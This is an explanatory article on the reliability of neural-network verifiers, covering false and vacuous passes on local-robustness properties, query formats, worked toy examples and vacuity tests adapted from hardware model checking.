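# Reliability of neural-network verifiers: false and vacuous passes, and how to detect them

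## What a neural-network verifier is asked and what its answers mean

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a statement about what a neural network computes on every input in some region. It uses mathematical argument to cover the region as a whole. Testing covers only chosen inputs, and a region usually holds far more inputs than anyone could run, so a network can pass every test and still produce an error on an untested input. Engineers want proofs for networks used in aircraft collision avoidance, medicine or driving, where one wrong output can cause serious harm.

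A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. If a verifier reports success on every property it receives, even for inputs that the network plainly gets wrong, the properties may be vacuous or may not be the ones the user intended. The code may also contain a bug, or rounding errors may have made the result invalid. Telling these causes apart requires a precise description of the verifier's inputs and outputs.

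### Networks, properties and local robustness

A verifier treats a neural network as a function. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the predicted class. The network computes the logits in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

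A property states that every input meeting a precondition gives an output meeting a postcondition. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write this with a set of inputs and a set of outputs: if $x \in \mathcal{X}$, then $f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$. A single counterexample, meaning an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition, makes the property false. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a function that adds 1 to its input, with the property that if the input is at most 0.1, the result is at most 1. The input 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives 1.1. A more realistic example in the same book is a network that scores steering actions for an aircraft and picks the action with the lowest score. The property is that if an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and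 slow, and the aircraft is fast, then the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

Most work on classifiers concerns one kind of property, local robustness. Take an input $x_0$, a required class $c$ and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. The precondition admits every input that differs from $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, which makes a box around $x_0$. The postcondition is that the network predicts $c$. To put this in a formula one needs the margin, which is the logit of the required class minus the highest logit among the other classes:

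$$m(x) = \min_{i \neq c} \, \big( f_c(x) - f_i(x) \big)$$

With logits of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, and the first class required, the margin is 0.7. Local robustness, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define it, is the statement that the margin stays positive over the whole box:

$$m(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

A tie gives a margin of exactly zero and counts as a failure.

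Papers differ on which class the verifier should require. Zhou and colleagues use the true label of $x_0$, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the class the network predicts at $x_0$. The two properties differ only when the network misclassifies $x_0$.

### From a property to a counterexample query

Most verifiers receive a property in negated form, as a query for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. The property holds exactly when no such input exists. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *NeuralSAT* therefore builds the query by joining the network's equations, the precondition and the negated postcondition with "and".

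The answer sat (for "satisfiable") means that some input satisfies all three parts. That input is a counterexample, so the property fails. The answer unsat means that no input satisfies all three, so the property holds. Most tools therefore report a "pass" as unsat. A verifier may also stop without an answer or run out of time, leaving it unknown whether the property holds.

The postcondition for robustness is a conjunction, because the required class must score higher than each of the other classes. The query negates this, which gives a disjunction, so a counterexample needs only one other class to score at least as high as the required one. With ten classes, the query has nine alternatives. Some methods accept only conjunctions, including the one in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), so their users have to pose nine separate queries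 in this case. Robustness follows only if all nine return unsat.

Two file formats carry all this in practice. ONNX stores the network, as a graph of operations together with its trained weights. VNN-LIB stores the query, as a text file of assertions about inputs (X) and outputs (Y). Leaving out the declarations, a robustness query for a network with two inputs and three classes might look like this, with $x_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and class 0 required:

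```
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

The last line describes the failure rather than the desired behaviour, and the query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true together. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the format had neither a formal syntax nor a formal semantics, and that tool builders had implemented mutually incompatible variants of it. Version 2.0 defines both. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so the exact function that a network file represents depends partly on convention.

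### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it returns unsat only when no counterexample exists, so it never gives a false pass. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query.

Papers differ in how they use these terms, especially "completeness". Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every true property, which is their only requirement. A program that always answered "true" would therefore be complete, while one that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Both programs are useless, but only soundness protects someone who relies on a pass.

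Both kinds of shortfall occur in working tools, including entrants to VNN-COMP, a competition held yearly since 2020 in which the organisers run verifiers on a common set of queries. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the entrants' own descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, makes one attempt at a proof and returns "unknown" if that attempt fails, so it is incomplete by design. SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs from sampled points and returns unsat when the estimate excludes a violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound"; a counterexample can lie between the samples.

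For most other verifiers, soundness is a theorem about the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues caution that an implementation of a sound algorithm may still contain bugs. The theorem also usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds its results.

### Two ways of reaching unsat

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, stress that a verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, and not merely that none turned up. Their toy network shows how that is possible. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and one output:

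$$\text{output} = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

The property to prove is that the output always exceeds −5. (It does. The lowest value is −4, at the corner where both inputs are 2, and again at the opposite corner.)

One way is to bound the outputs over the whole box, layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. The sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 4, and the output lies between −8 and 0. This range is correct but too loose to prove the bound of −5, because it lets both ReLUs reach 4 at once, although one is always zero when the other is positive. Better methods keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. On this range, a straight line bounds each ReLU from above: $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) \le (s+4)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s) \le (4-s)/2$. These upper bounds add up to 4 for every $s$, so the output is at least −4 and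 the property holds. For robustness, the verifier bounds the margin, and a lower bound above zero means unsat. The computed range always contains every output the network can produce, but it may also contain outputs the network can't produce. So if the whole range satisfies the property, the property is proved, but if part of the range violates it, the property may still hold. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes that a tool that treats a failed proof as a refutation will raise false alarms.

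The other way is to split the problem into cases. In the toy network, if $s$ is zero or positive, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 4, so the output is at least −4. If $s$ is negative, the same argument works with the roles swapped. The two cases cover the box, so no counterexample exists. Branch and bound does this systematically. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier splits the input region, or splits on a neuron whose sign the bounds leave open, and then computes new bounds for each piece. It stops when it has certified every piece or found a counterexample in one. In the version that Isac and colleagues describe, a linear-programming routine handles the linear part of the query, and the verifier splits on a ReLU when the routine's solution violates it. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, only linear problems remain, so in principle the search can answer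 every query, but $n$ undecided ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Most modern verifiers combine the two, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). A typical unsat answer therefore rests on many separate claims, one for each case that the search closed. A single wrongly closed case produces a false pass if it contains the only counterexample.

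### Five tools

Five verifiers recur in the literature on false passes.

- α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, runs bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It took first place in both tracks of VNN-COMP 2026.
- NeuralSAT, from George Mason University and the University of Virginia, takes its search procedure from general-purpose logic solvers, including their habit of recording dead ends so as not to enter them twice.
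- PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, pushes zonotopes (a family of symmetric many-sided shapes) through the layers to enclose the possible outputs.
- nnenum, from Stony Brook University, does something similar for ReLU networks with star sets, which are a more general kind of shape.
- Marabou, chiefly from Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, belongs to the solver family. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a case analysis over linear constraints that alternates with bound propagation. It did not enter the 2026 competition.

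### What comes with each answer

A sat answer comes with an input. Anyone can run the network on that input, check that it lies in the region, and see whether the output is wrong. Nobody has to trust the verifier, or even know how it works. (Cases very close to the boundary can depend on rounding.)

Isac and colleagues start from the observation that an error found by a verifier is easy to confirm, but an unsat answer, which reports that no error exists, typically comes with no witness. The user therefore has nothing to check, even though the answer may depend on hours of computation over thousands of cases.

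Unchecked unsat answers make up a large share of what verifiers return. For the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues count 3,164 queries settled by α,β-CROWN, 1,182 as sat and 1,982 as unsat. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook built in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code, came second and returned 1,947 unsat answers. None of these appears in the competition's count of incorrect results, which is encouraging, but an unsat answer is counted as incorrect only if somebody has a counterexample to it. A false unsat answer can therefore go undetected for years, whereas a single run of the network is enough to expose a false sat answer. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, observes that the true answer to a query is in general not known in advance, and that even leading verifiers sometimes disagree.

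A verifier's correct sat answers are limited evidence that its unsat answers are correct. Duong and colleagues explain that NeuralSAT, like most high-performing verifiers, begins with a quick search for counterexamples and starts its computationally intensive reasoning only if that search finds none. A tool can therefore refute many false properties without ever running the code that produces unsat.

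The direct remedy is a proof certificate, which records the reasoning behind an unsat answer so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou can produce one on request, but only with some of its features switched on. VNN-COMP does not require certificates; Ladner and colleagues list that as a "longer term goal".

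## Why a pass on a misclassified input is a warning

An unsat answer is usually hard to check, but not when the network misclassifies the input at the centre of the box. If the property requires the true label, it cannot hold around such an input. The argument has three premises:

1. The property requires the network to predict the true label at every point of the box.
2. The centre lies in the box.
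3. The network predicts some other class at the centre.

It follows that the centre is a counterexample. The correct answer to the query is sat, and a pass is false. In terms of the margin,

$$\min_{x \in \text{box}} m(x) \;\le\; m(x_0) \;\le\; 0,$$

whereas robustness needs the left-hand side to be positive. The third premise takes one ordinary run of the network, and the other two take a look at the query. Nobody needs a solver. The radius makes no difference, because the centre is at distance zero from itself.

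A pass on a misclassified input is also odd because most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, which should succeed almost at once around such an input. (In SuperSimple, according to Ladner and colleagues, this search is an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a wrong output.) If the tool still reports a pass, either the search and the proof both went wrong, or both ran on a different problem from the one the user had in mind. Because of the second possibility, the premises need checking before anyone blames the verifier.

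### Four cases on a small network

The following network has two inputs and three classes, and is small enough to check by hand:

$$y_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_2 = 0.1$$

The network's prediction depends only on the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$. It predicts class 0 when $d$ is above 0.1, class 1 when $d$ is below −0.1, and class 2 in between. At the centre (0.7, 0.3), $d$ is 0.4, the logits are (0.4, 0, 0.1), and the prediction is class 0.

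Four properties around this centre differ in the required class and the radius. Case A requires class 0 with ε = 0.1, and case B requires class 0 with ε = 0.3. Cases C and D keep ε = 0.1 but require class 1 and class 2. Their counterexample queries are:

```
A:  0.6 <= x1 <= 0.8,  0.2 <= x2 <= 0.4,  and (y1 >= y0 or y2 >= y0)
B:  0.4 <= x1 <= 1.0,  0.0 <= x2 <= 0.6,  and (y1 >= y0 or y2 >= y0)
C:  0.6 <= x1 <= 0.8,  0.2 <= x2 <= 0.4,  and (y0 >= y1 or y2 >= y1)
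D:  0.6 <= x1 <= 0.8,  0.2 <= x2 <= 0.4,  and (y0 >= y2 or y1 >= y2)
```

In case A, $d$ runs from 0.2 to 0.6, so the logit $y_0$ is at least 0.2, while $y_1$ is 0 and $y_2$ is 0.1. The margin is smallest at the corner (0.6, 0.4), where it is 0.1, so the property holds.

The wider box of case B lets $d$ fall to −0.2. At the corner (0.4, 0.6) the logits are (0, 0.2, 0.1), the network predicts class 1, and the property fails. The counterexamples are all the points with $d \le 0.1$, and they fill one eighth of the box. The centre isn't one of them, so a run on the centre alone would not reveal the failure.

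Cases C and D fail at the centre of the box, where $y_0 = 0.4$ is larger than the required output ($y_1 = 0$ in C, $y_2 = 0.1$ in D). Every other point of the box is also a counterexample, since $y_0$ never drops below 0.2.

| Case | Required class | ε | Margin at the centre | Lowest margin in the box | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | unsat |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | sat |
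| C | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | sat |
| D | 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | sat |

A verifier that returns unsat on all four has given three false passes.

### True label or predicted label

The first premise fails if the property requires the network's own prediction instead of the true label, which is how Szász and colleagues define robustness. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) attributes this definition to most earlier work. Under this definition, the centre can't be a counterexample, because every point is compared with the class the network gives the centre. A pass on a misclassified input may then be correct, but it means only that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the box. On the example network, the queries for C and D would become the query for A, and unsat would be the right answer to all three. Case B would still fail.

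Other definitions of robustness require the correct label. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) calls a network robust on a set of inputs if it classifies every input in the set correctly. Some papers mix the two definitions. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines robustness as an unchanged classification, then explains the verifier's lower bound in terms of the logit of the "true class". Mixing them causes problems only when someone verifies a misclassified input.

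For SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues generate random centres, give each a random label (0 or 1), and train networks to reproduce those labels. Because the labels are assigned before training, a network can get one wrong, and the query requires the assigned label either way.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a benchmark of properties that hold by construction. The three-premise argument doesn't apply to one family of its instances, networks that compute polynomials, because their centres can't be misclassified. Each centre is a point slightly more than ε away from a chosen point on the boundary between two classes. It comes from no dataset and has no true label, although the benchmark's general definition mentions a "correct class". The verifier has to prove that the difference between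 the two logits has the same sign throughout the box as it has at the centre.

If a property uses the predicted label, a few passes on misclassified inputs are normal when ε is small. Because the logits change continuously, any input without a tie between its top classes has a positive robustness radius, the distance up to which the prediction provably stays the same. Passes on misclassified inputs should become rarer as ε grows, and sooner than passes on correctly classified inputs do. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) offers some evidence for this difference, from a network of only 100 neurons trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. It measured exact radii for 100 correctly classified test images, 100 misclassified ones and several sets of adversarial images, and the correctly classified images had much larger radii than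 the rest. If every misclassified input still passes at a large ε, the choice of label is probably not the whole explanation.

The true label can also be doubtful. Afzal and colleagues collected counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They used an ensemble of other classifiers to determine which labels were acceptable for each image. The network's predicted class was among the acceptable labels for 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones. A misclassified test image may be similarly ambiguous, such as a 7 that looks like a 1. The network's answer is then more reasonable, but the pass still isn't justified, because the verifier must use the label in the query, even a poor one, and the network assigns the centre a different label.

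### Whether the centre is in the box

The second premise is trivially true in the mathematical definition, even when the property lets only some input coordinates vary, but it can be false in a query file.

Many image networks expect normalised pixels. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2, and preprocessing subtracts a mean of 0.5 and divides by 0.25, so the network receives −1.2. With ε = 0.1, the interval for this pixel runs from −1.3 to −1.1. If a script clips all bounds to the range from 0 to 1, which would be right for raw pixels, that interval becomes the single value 0, and the box no longer contains the original input. The verifier then checks a different image, and a pass may be correct for that image.

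Sometimes the original input lies outside the region by design. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, describe a benchmark in which a generative model produces sheared versions of an MNIST digit. The region is a ball around the average shear in the generator's input space. A classifier could get the original digit wrong and still classify every sheared version in the region correctly, so the point to test is the average shear.

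The third premise may also be wrong. The run may have used another copy of the network or different preprocessing, or the user may have taken the highest output as the prediction when the lowest is the correct one to use.

A user can check an unsat result on a misclassified input by evaluating the query at the centre. The first step is to check that each coordinate of the centre, exactly as the network receives it, lies between the bounds in the query file. The second is to run the same network file that the verifier received and put the resulting logits into the query's output assertions. If the centre is within the bounds and all the assertions are true, it is a counterexample to the query as written, and unsat is wrong whatever the user intended. If the network misclassifies the input but an assertion is false, the query does not express true-label robustness around that input, and the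 verifier may have answered it correctly.

### Innocent reasons for an all-pass run

A run in which every property passes isn't suspicious in itself. Troxell and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 225 VeriStress-GT instances, all of which have true properties. It returned unsat on 193, timed out on 32, and correctly never returned sat.

Some of these networks predict the same class for every possible input. One construction arranges ReLUs in pairs whose two inputs always add up to $2\gamma$, with $\gamma > 0$, so at least one of the two is $\gamma$ or more. The network takes the larger value from each pair and uses the smallest of these as the logit of the required class. All other logits are zero, so the margin is at least $\gamma$ everywhere. In another construction, the first layers map the whole box to a single point, so the rest of the network, however large, has a constant output on the box.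 A badly trained network can behave much like this if it has learned to predict the same class for every input.

A tiny radius can have the same effect. On the example network, every property centred at (0.7, 0.3) that requires class 0 holds for ε below 0.15. As ε approaches zero, such a property requires little more than a correct prediction at the centre.

Neither a constant network nor a small radius can explain a pass on a misclassified input when the property uses true labels. A constant network misclassifies about 90% of a test set with ten equally common classes, and each misclassified input is a counterexample to its own property. Shrinking the radius doesn't remove that counterexample, because the input is the centre of the box.

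The third innocent explanation is that somebody removed the misclassified inputs before the verifier ran. This is common and sensible, because the answer for such an input is known in advance, a quick search finds the counterexample, and benchmark organisers want to measure how well tools prove things. But misclassified inputs are also the easiest known-false instances to obtain. If they are removed and the benchmark has no other false properties, a program that always prints "unsat" will get a perfect score.

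Something close to this happened at VNN-COMP 2023. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed a benchmark with two small vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models. These networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a random sample of 100 images would contain about 40 errors for each. But the team left out every image for which an attack found a counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, the attack used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and an attack that strong is very unlikely to miss an image that the network already misclassifies. The team also removed images that were easy to verify, then kept 100 per network. Zhou and colleagues report that Marabou returned a pass on 100% of this benchmark and that no entrant could falsify a single instance. Although the result looked plausible, the α,β-CROWN team later discovered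 that Marabou's results on these networks were unsound, as Brix and colleagues note in a footnote.

The benchmark was still in use in 2026, with an added caveat that this version may not reveal soundness problems. The same team took more care with its benchmark on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. To catch unsound results, it kept instances with known adversarial examples, which make up about 18% of that benchmark.

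### Verified accuracy against ordinary accuracy

The misclassified-input argument also gives a check on a whole test set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset $\mathcal{X}$ as

$$\frac{|S|}{|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs that the verifier certifies as robust. With true labels this fraction is the verified accuracy. If the verifier is sound, $S$ contains only correctly classified inputs, so verified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. An incomplete verifier misses some robust inputs, which only lowers the figure. Any excess over ordinary accuracy therefore means that at least one pass is false, or that the queries did not express the intended property.

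On an unfiltered sample, the Marabou result would have failed this check, with a verified accuracy of 100% against an ordinary accuracy of about 60%. The check could not be applied to the filtered benchmark, because a pass rate among correctly classified inputs can legitimately reach 100%. Multiplying that pass rate by the ordinary accuracy gives the verified accuracy, so a perfect pass rate on all the correctly classified images would mean a verified accuracy of 59.78%, equal to the ordinary accuracy.

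Comparing verified accuracy with test accuracy catches only gross faults. Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 test inputs correctly and is robust on 300 of those. A verifier that passes these 300 and also 100 misclassified inputs reports a verified accuracy of 40%. This is below the test accuracy of 60%, so the comparison misses the false passes. It is better to look for individual inputs that the network misclassifies and the verifier passes. This finds all 100 false passes and takes 1,000 runs of the network, which is usually trivial compared with the computation needed for verification.

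This check finds nothing when the centre is correctly classified, as in case B. The centre is also correctly classified in all 206 instances with hidden counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues kept in SoundnessBench. In every coordinate, the planted counterexample lies at least 98% of the way from the centre to the edge of the box.

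## Vacuous passes: properties that hold whatever the network does

A verifier that makes no mistake can still pass every property, even for misclassified inputs. This can happen when the precondition admits no input, so the region excludes even the misclassified one, or when the postcondition allows every output, so the property never requires the true label. In both cases unsat is the correct answer, but the pass is vacuous because the verifier would return it for any network. If the precondition admits no input, the verifier would also return it for any postcondition.

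Evaluating the query at the centre exposes both faults when the input is misclassified. Correctly classified inputs require other checks, which hardware engineers have been developing since the 1990s.

### Antecedent failure in hardware

A model checker is a program that examines every reachable state of a design, such as a chip, to see whether a formula about its behaviour over time holds. The standard example of such a formula is "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A design in which no request ever occurs satisfies it. The circuit that sends acknowledgments could be broken or missing, and the model checker would still report success. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the first name for this problem, "antecedent failure", to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. (The antecedent is the "if" part of an if-then statement.)

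Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, as quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the part of the model that supplies the design's inputs). The figure comes from one laboratory's work on chips, so it is not an estimate for neural-network queries. The finding prompted a good deal of research, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step after a pass. That paper is about the software that supervises AI agents, where people write the checks by hand and no tool tests whether a check constrains anything. Someone who generates network queries with a home-made script is in much the same position.

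### The replacement test

Kupferman and Vardi extended the work of Beer and colleagues to more kinds of formula. Under the definition that came out of this research, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it could be replaced with anything and the formula would still hold. This definition is still in use, for example in *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips.

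Nobody can try every replacement, but two are enough. For a system $M$, a formula $\varphi$ and a part $\psi$ of it, the theorem is that $\psi$ does not affect $\varphi$ in $M$ exactly when

$$M \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{true}] \iff M \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{false}],$$

where $M \models \varphi$ means that $M$ satisfies $\varphi$, and the arrow marks a replacement. In the request example, $\psi$ is "an acknowledgment eventually follows". With "true" in its place, the formula holds in every system. With "false" in its place, the formula holds only if no request ever occurs, because any request would have to be followed by something impossible. If the formula passes even then, the acknowledgment played no part in the original pass. Only the run with "false" tells the engineer anything here, since "false" is the hardest demand one could put in that position.

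Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the same idea as a search for properties that would still pass if strengthened. A small network in *Scalable DNN verification using Constraint Solving*, slides by NeuralSAT developer ThanhVu Nguyen, shows the opposite case. Its output is at most 0 over a whole box of inputs, but even strengthening the property to "below 0" makes it fail, so the pass depends on what the postcondition requires.

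The test with two constants is reliable when the part being replaced occurs only once. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example "p holds in every next state, or p fails in every next state". This formula holds whether p is always true or always false, so p appears irrelevant under the test. But the formula is false if p is true in one possible next state and false in another. The same problem exists in network queries, where one logit usually appears in several comparisons, so it is safer to replace the whole output condition at once.

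### Empty preconditions

Replacing the postcondition of a network property with "false" leaves the statement that no input satisfies the precondition. The network counterpart of antecedent failure is therefore an empty precondition. When the precondition concerns only the inputs, as in local robustness, whether it is empty depends only on how someone wrote the query.

The simplest way to get an empty input box is to give an input a lower bound above its upper bound. Suppose a script meant for raw pixels raises every lower bound to at least 0 and cuts every upper bound to at most 1. A normalised pixel with the interval from −1.3 to −1.1 then has to be at least 0 and at most −1.1, which is impossible. One such pixel makes the whole box empty, even if thousands of other pixels have valid intervals, so the verifier correctly returns unsat whichever class the user requires.

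Constraints can also contradict each other even when every interval is non-empty. If the precondition of case A also included $x_2 \ge x_1$, no input would satisfy it, because $x_1$ is at least 0.6 and $x_2$ is at most 0.4.

Contradictions of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary software verification. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) re-examined 169 small proofs that Amazon Web Services maintains for one of its C libraries. They found no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications. One specification, in simplified form, checked an assertion only if a number $a$ was both less than $b - 5$ and at least $b + 5$, so the assertion never ran. Amazon's code-coverage check missed the bug, which may have been there for several years. A vacuity check, which tests whether execution can reach each assertion, found it.

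### Postconditions that every network meets

A postcondition can be just as empty. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise requirements written in English. One requirement was that a vehicle's speed goes over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect, "at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, *then* it stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds".

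Every vehicle satisfies this, even a parked car. If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in those 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the condition holds there. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the full 30 seconds, so the condition holds at the start. Writing "and" instead of "if … then" would have given the intended requirement.

For classifiers, a similar accident is to swap "there is a label" and "for every input". An example has been in print for years. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines local robustness on a region $\eta$ by the formula

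$$\forall x \in \eta \;\; \exists\, l \;\; \forall j: \; f_l(x) \ge f_j(x).$$

In words, for every input there is a label whose logit is at least as high as all the others. That is true of every network on every region, because any finite list of numbers has a highest entry. The sentence below the formula gives the order that the survey intended, in which one label has to serve for the entire region:

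$$\exists\, l \;\; \forall x \in \eta \;\; \forall j: \; f_l(x) \ge f_j(x).$$

The mistake is only in the notation, and the explanation in words is correct. But the 2020 journal version, which Nguyen's slides reproduce, has the same formula, and anyone who translated it literally would get a property that every network satisfies.

Case B shows the difference. At (0.7, 0.3) the highest logit belongs to class 0, at (0.5, 0.5) to class 2 and at (0.4, 0.6) to class 1. Each point has some highest label, so the printed formula holds. No single label is highest at all three, so the intended one fails. The counterexample query for the printed version, with three classes, has these output assertions:

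```
(assert (or (< Y_0 Y_1) (< Y_0 Y_2)))
(assert (or (< Y_1 Y_0) (< Y_1 Y_2)))
(assert (or (< Y_2 Y_0) (< Y_2 Y_1)))
```

Together, these lines require every logit to be lower than some other logit, even though each line looks reasonable by itself. No output can satisfy them all, so unsat is the right answer for any network.

The order "for every input, there is a label" is correct for targeted robustness, where the survey's next formula uses it. A label $j$ is fixed in advance, and at every input some other label must score higher than $j$, though not necessarily the same one each time. With $j = 1$, this property holds on the box of case A and fails on the box of case B, so it does constrain the network.

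The trivial version is also easy to encode. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, part of the manual for a language in which users write network properties, warns that verifiers can't handle a "there exists" inside a "for all", or the reverse. Labels are a special case because there are finitely many, so "there is a label" can be written as a list of alternatives. The printed order then fits in a single query, while the intended order needs one query per label, and robustness holds if at least one of them returns unsat. In practice people avoid this by fixing the label beforehand as the true or predicted class.

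### Testing a query for vacuity

Replacing the postcondition with "false" reveals an empty precondition but not a trivial postcondition. If the input region is non-empty, the changed property fails, which wrongly suggests that the original postcondition constrained the network. Detecting a trivial postcondition requires changing the network instead. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the corresponding problem in temporal logic, where it is not obvious how to define vacuity for a formula without a system that is meant to satisfy it. The problem is much easier for networks because the postcondition is usually just a few comparisons between numbers, and three tests are enough to check it.

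One check is to **find a point that satisfies the precondition**, which requires neither the network nor the verifier. For a box, comparing each lower bound with its upper bound is enough. If there are other linear constraints, a linear-programming solver can find a point or prove that none exists. For a robustness property, the natural point to try is the centre, which satisfies all four bounds in case A.

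**One check is to remove the output condition and run the verifier again.** The output assertions describe the failure, so replacing the postcondition with "false" means replacing these assertions with "true". The correct answer is then sat if any input meets the precondition, because the network gives some output for that input and any output is allowed. VNN-LIB 2.0 has no direct way to write "true". Roy and colleagues note that its typing rules reject comparisons without variables, such as 0 ≤ 1. But a query can have any number of assertions, including none, so the user can delete the output assertions. If a tool requires one, `(or (>= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_1))` is true for any two numbers.

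This is mathematically the same search for a point in the precondition, but the query now goes through the verifier's own parser and preprocessing. If the user has a point that satisfies the precondition and the verifier still returns unsat, the fault is in the verifier or in the conversion of the files.

One way to check for a vacuous pass is to replace the network and run the verifier again. If a random network changes the verdict, the pass was not vacuous, but an unchanged verdict is inconclusive because the random network may happen to satisfy the property. Constant networks give a more decisive test. Setting the last layer's weights to zero makes its biases the logits for every input, and the tester can choose those biases. If the precondition concerns only inputs and the postcondition only outputs, some constant network must violate the postcondition unless every network satisfies it.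 For local robustness, giving a wrong class the highest logit is enough to violate the property.

A replacement for the network should keep any operation that follows the last layer's weighted sums. If a network ends in a ReLU, its outputs can't be negative whatever its weights, so a postcondition that only requires non-negative outputs is trivial for that architecture. A replacement without the ReLU could output −1, which would violate the postcondition and hide that it is trivial.

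The table shows the test results for three queries, all unsat on the example network: case A, the swapped-quantifier property on the same box, and case A with the added constraint $x_2 \ge x_1$.

| Run | Case A | Swapped quantifiers | Empty precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unsat | unsat | unsat |
| Output condition removed | sat | sat | unsat |
| Constant logits (1, 0, 0) | unsat | unsat | unsat |
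| Constant logits (0, 1, 0) | sat | unsat | unsat |
| Constant logits (0, 0, 1) | sat | unsat | unsat |

Only case A's verdict depends on the network. Removing the output condition alone does not expose the swapped quantifiers, and testing with a single constant network with the wrong logits would have missed them too.

Another quick test is to check the opposite property. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) describes a tool that does something similar for Simulink models, which engineers use to design control systems. Before any deeper analysis, the tool runs a model checker on both the requirement and its negation, with no restriction on the inputs. It continues only if some inputs satisfy the requirement and others violate it. For a network property on a fixed region, the opposite is "every input in the region breaks the postcondition".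 The property and its opposite can both hold only if the region is empty. In case A, the opposite property is that the network never predicts class 0 in the box, which is false because it predicts class 0 at the centre.

### A false pass that looks like an empty precondition

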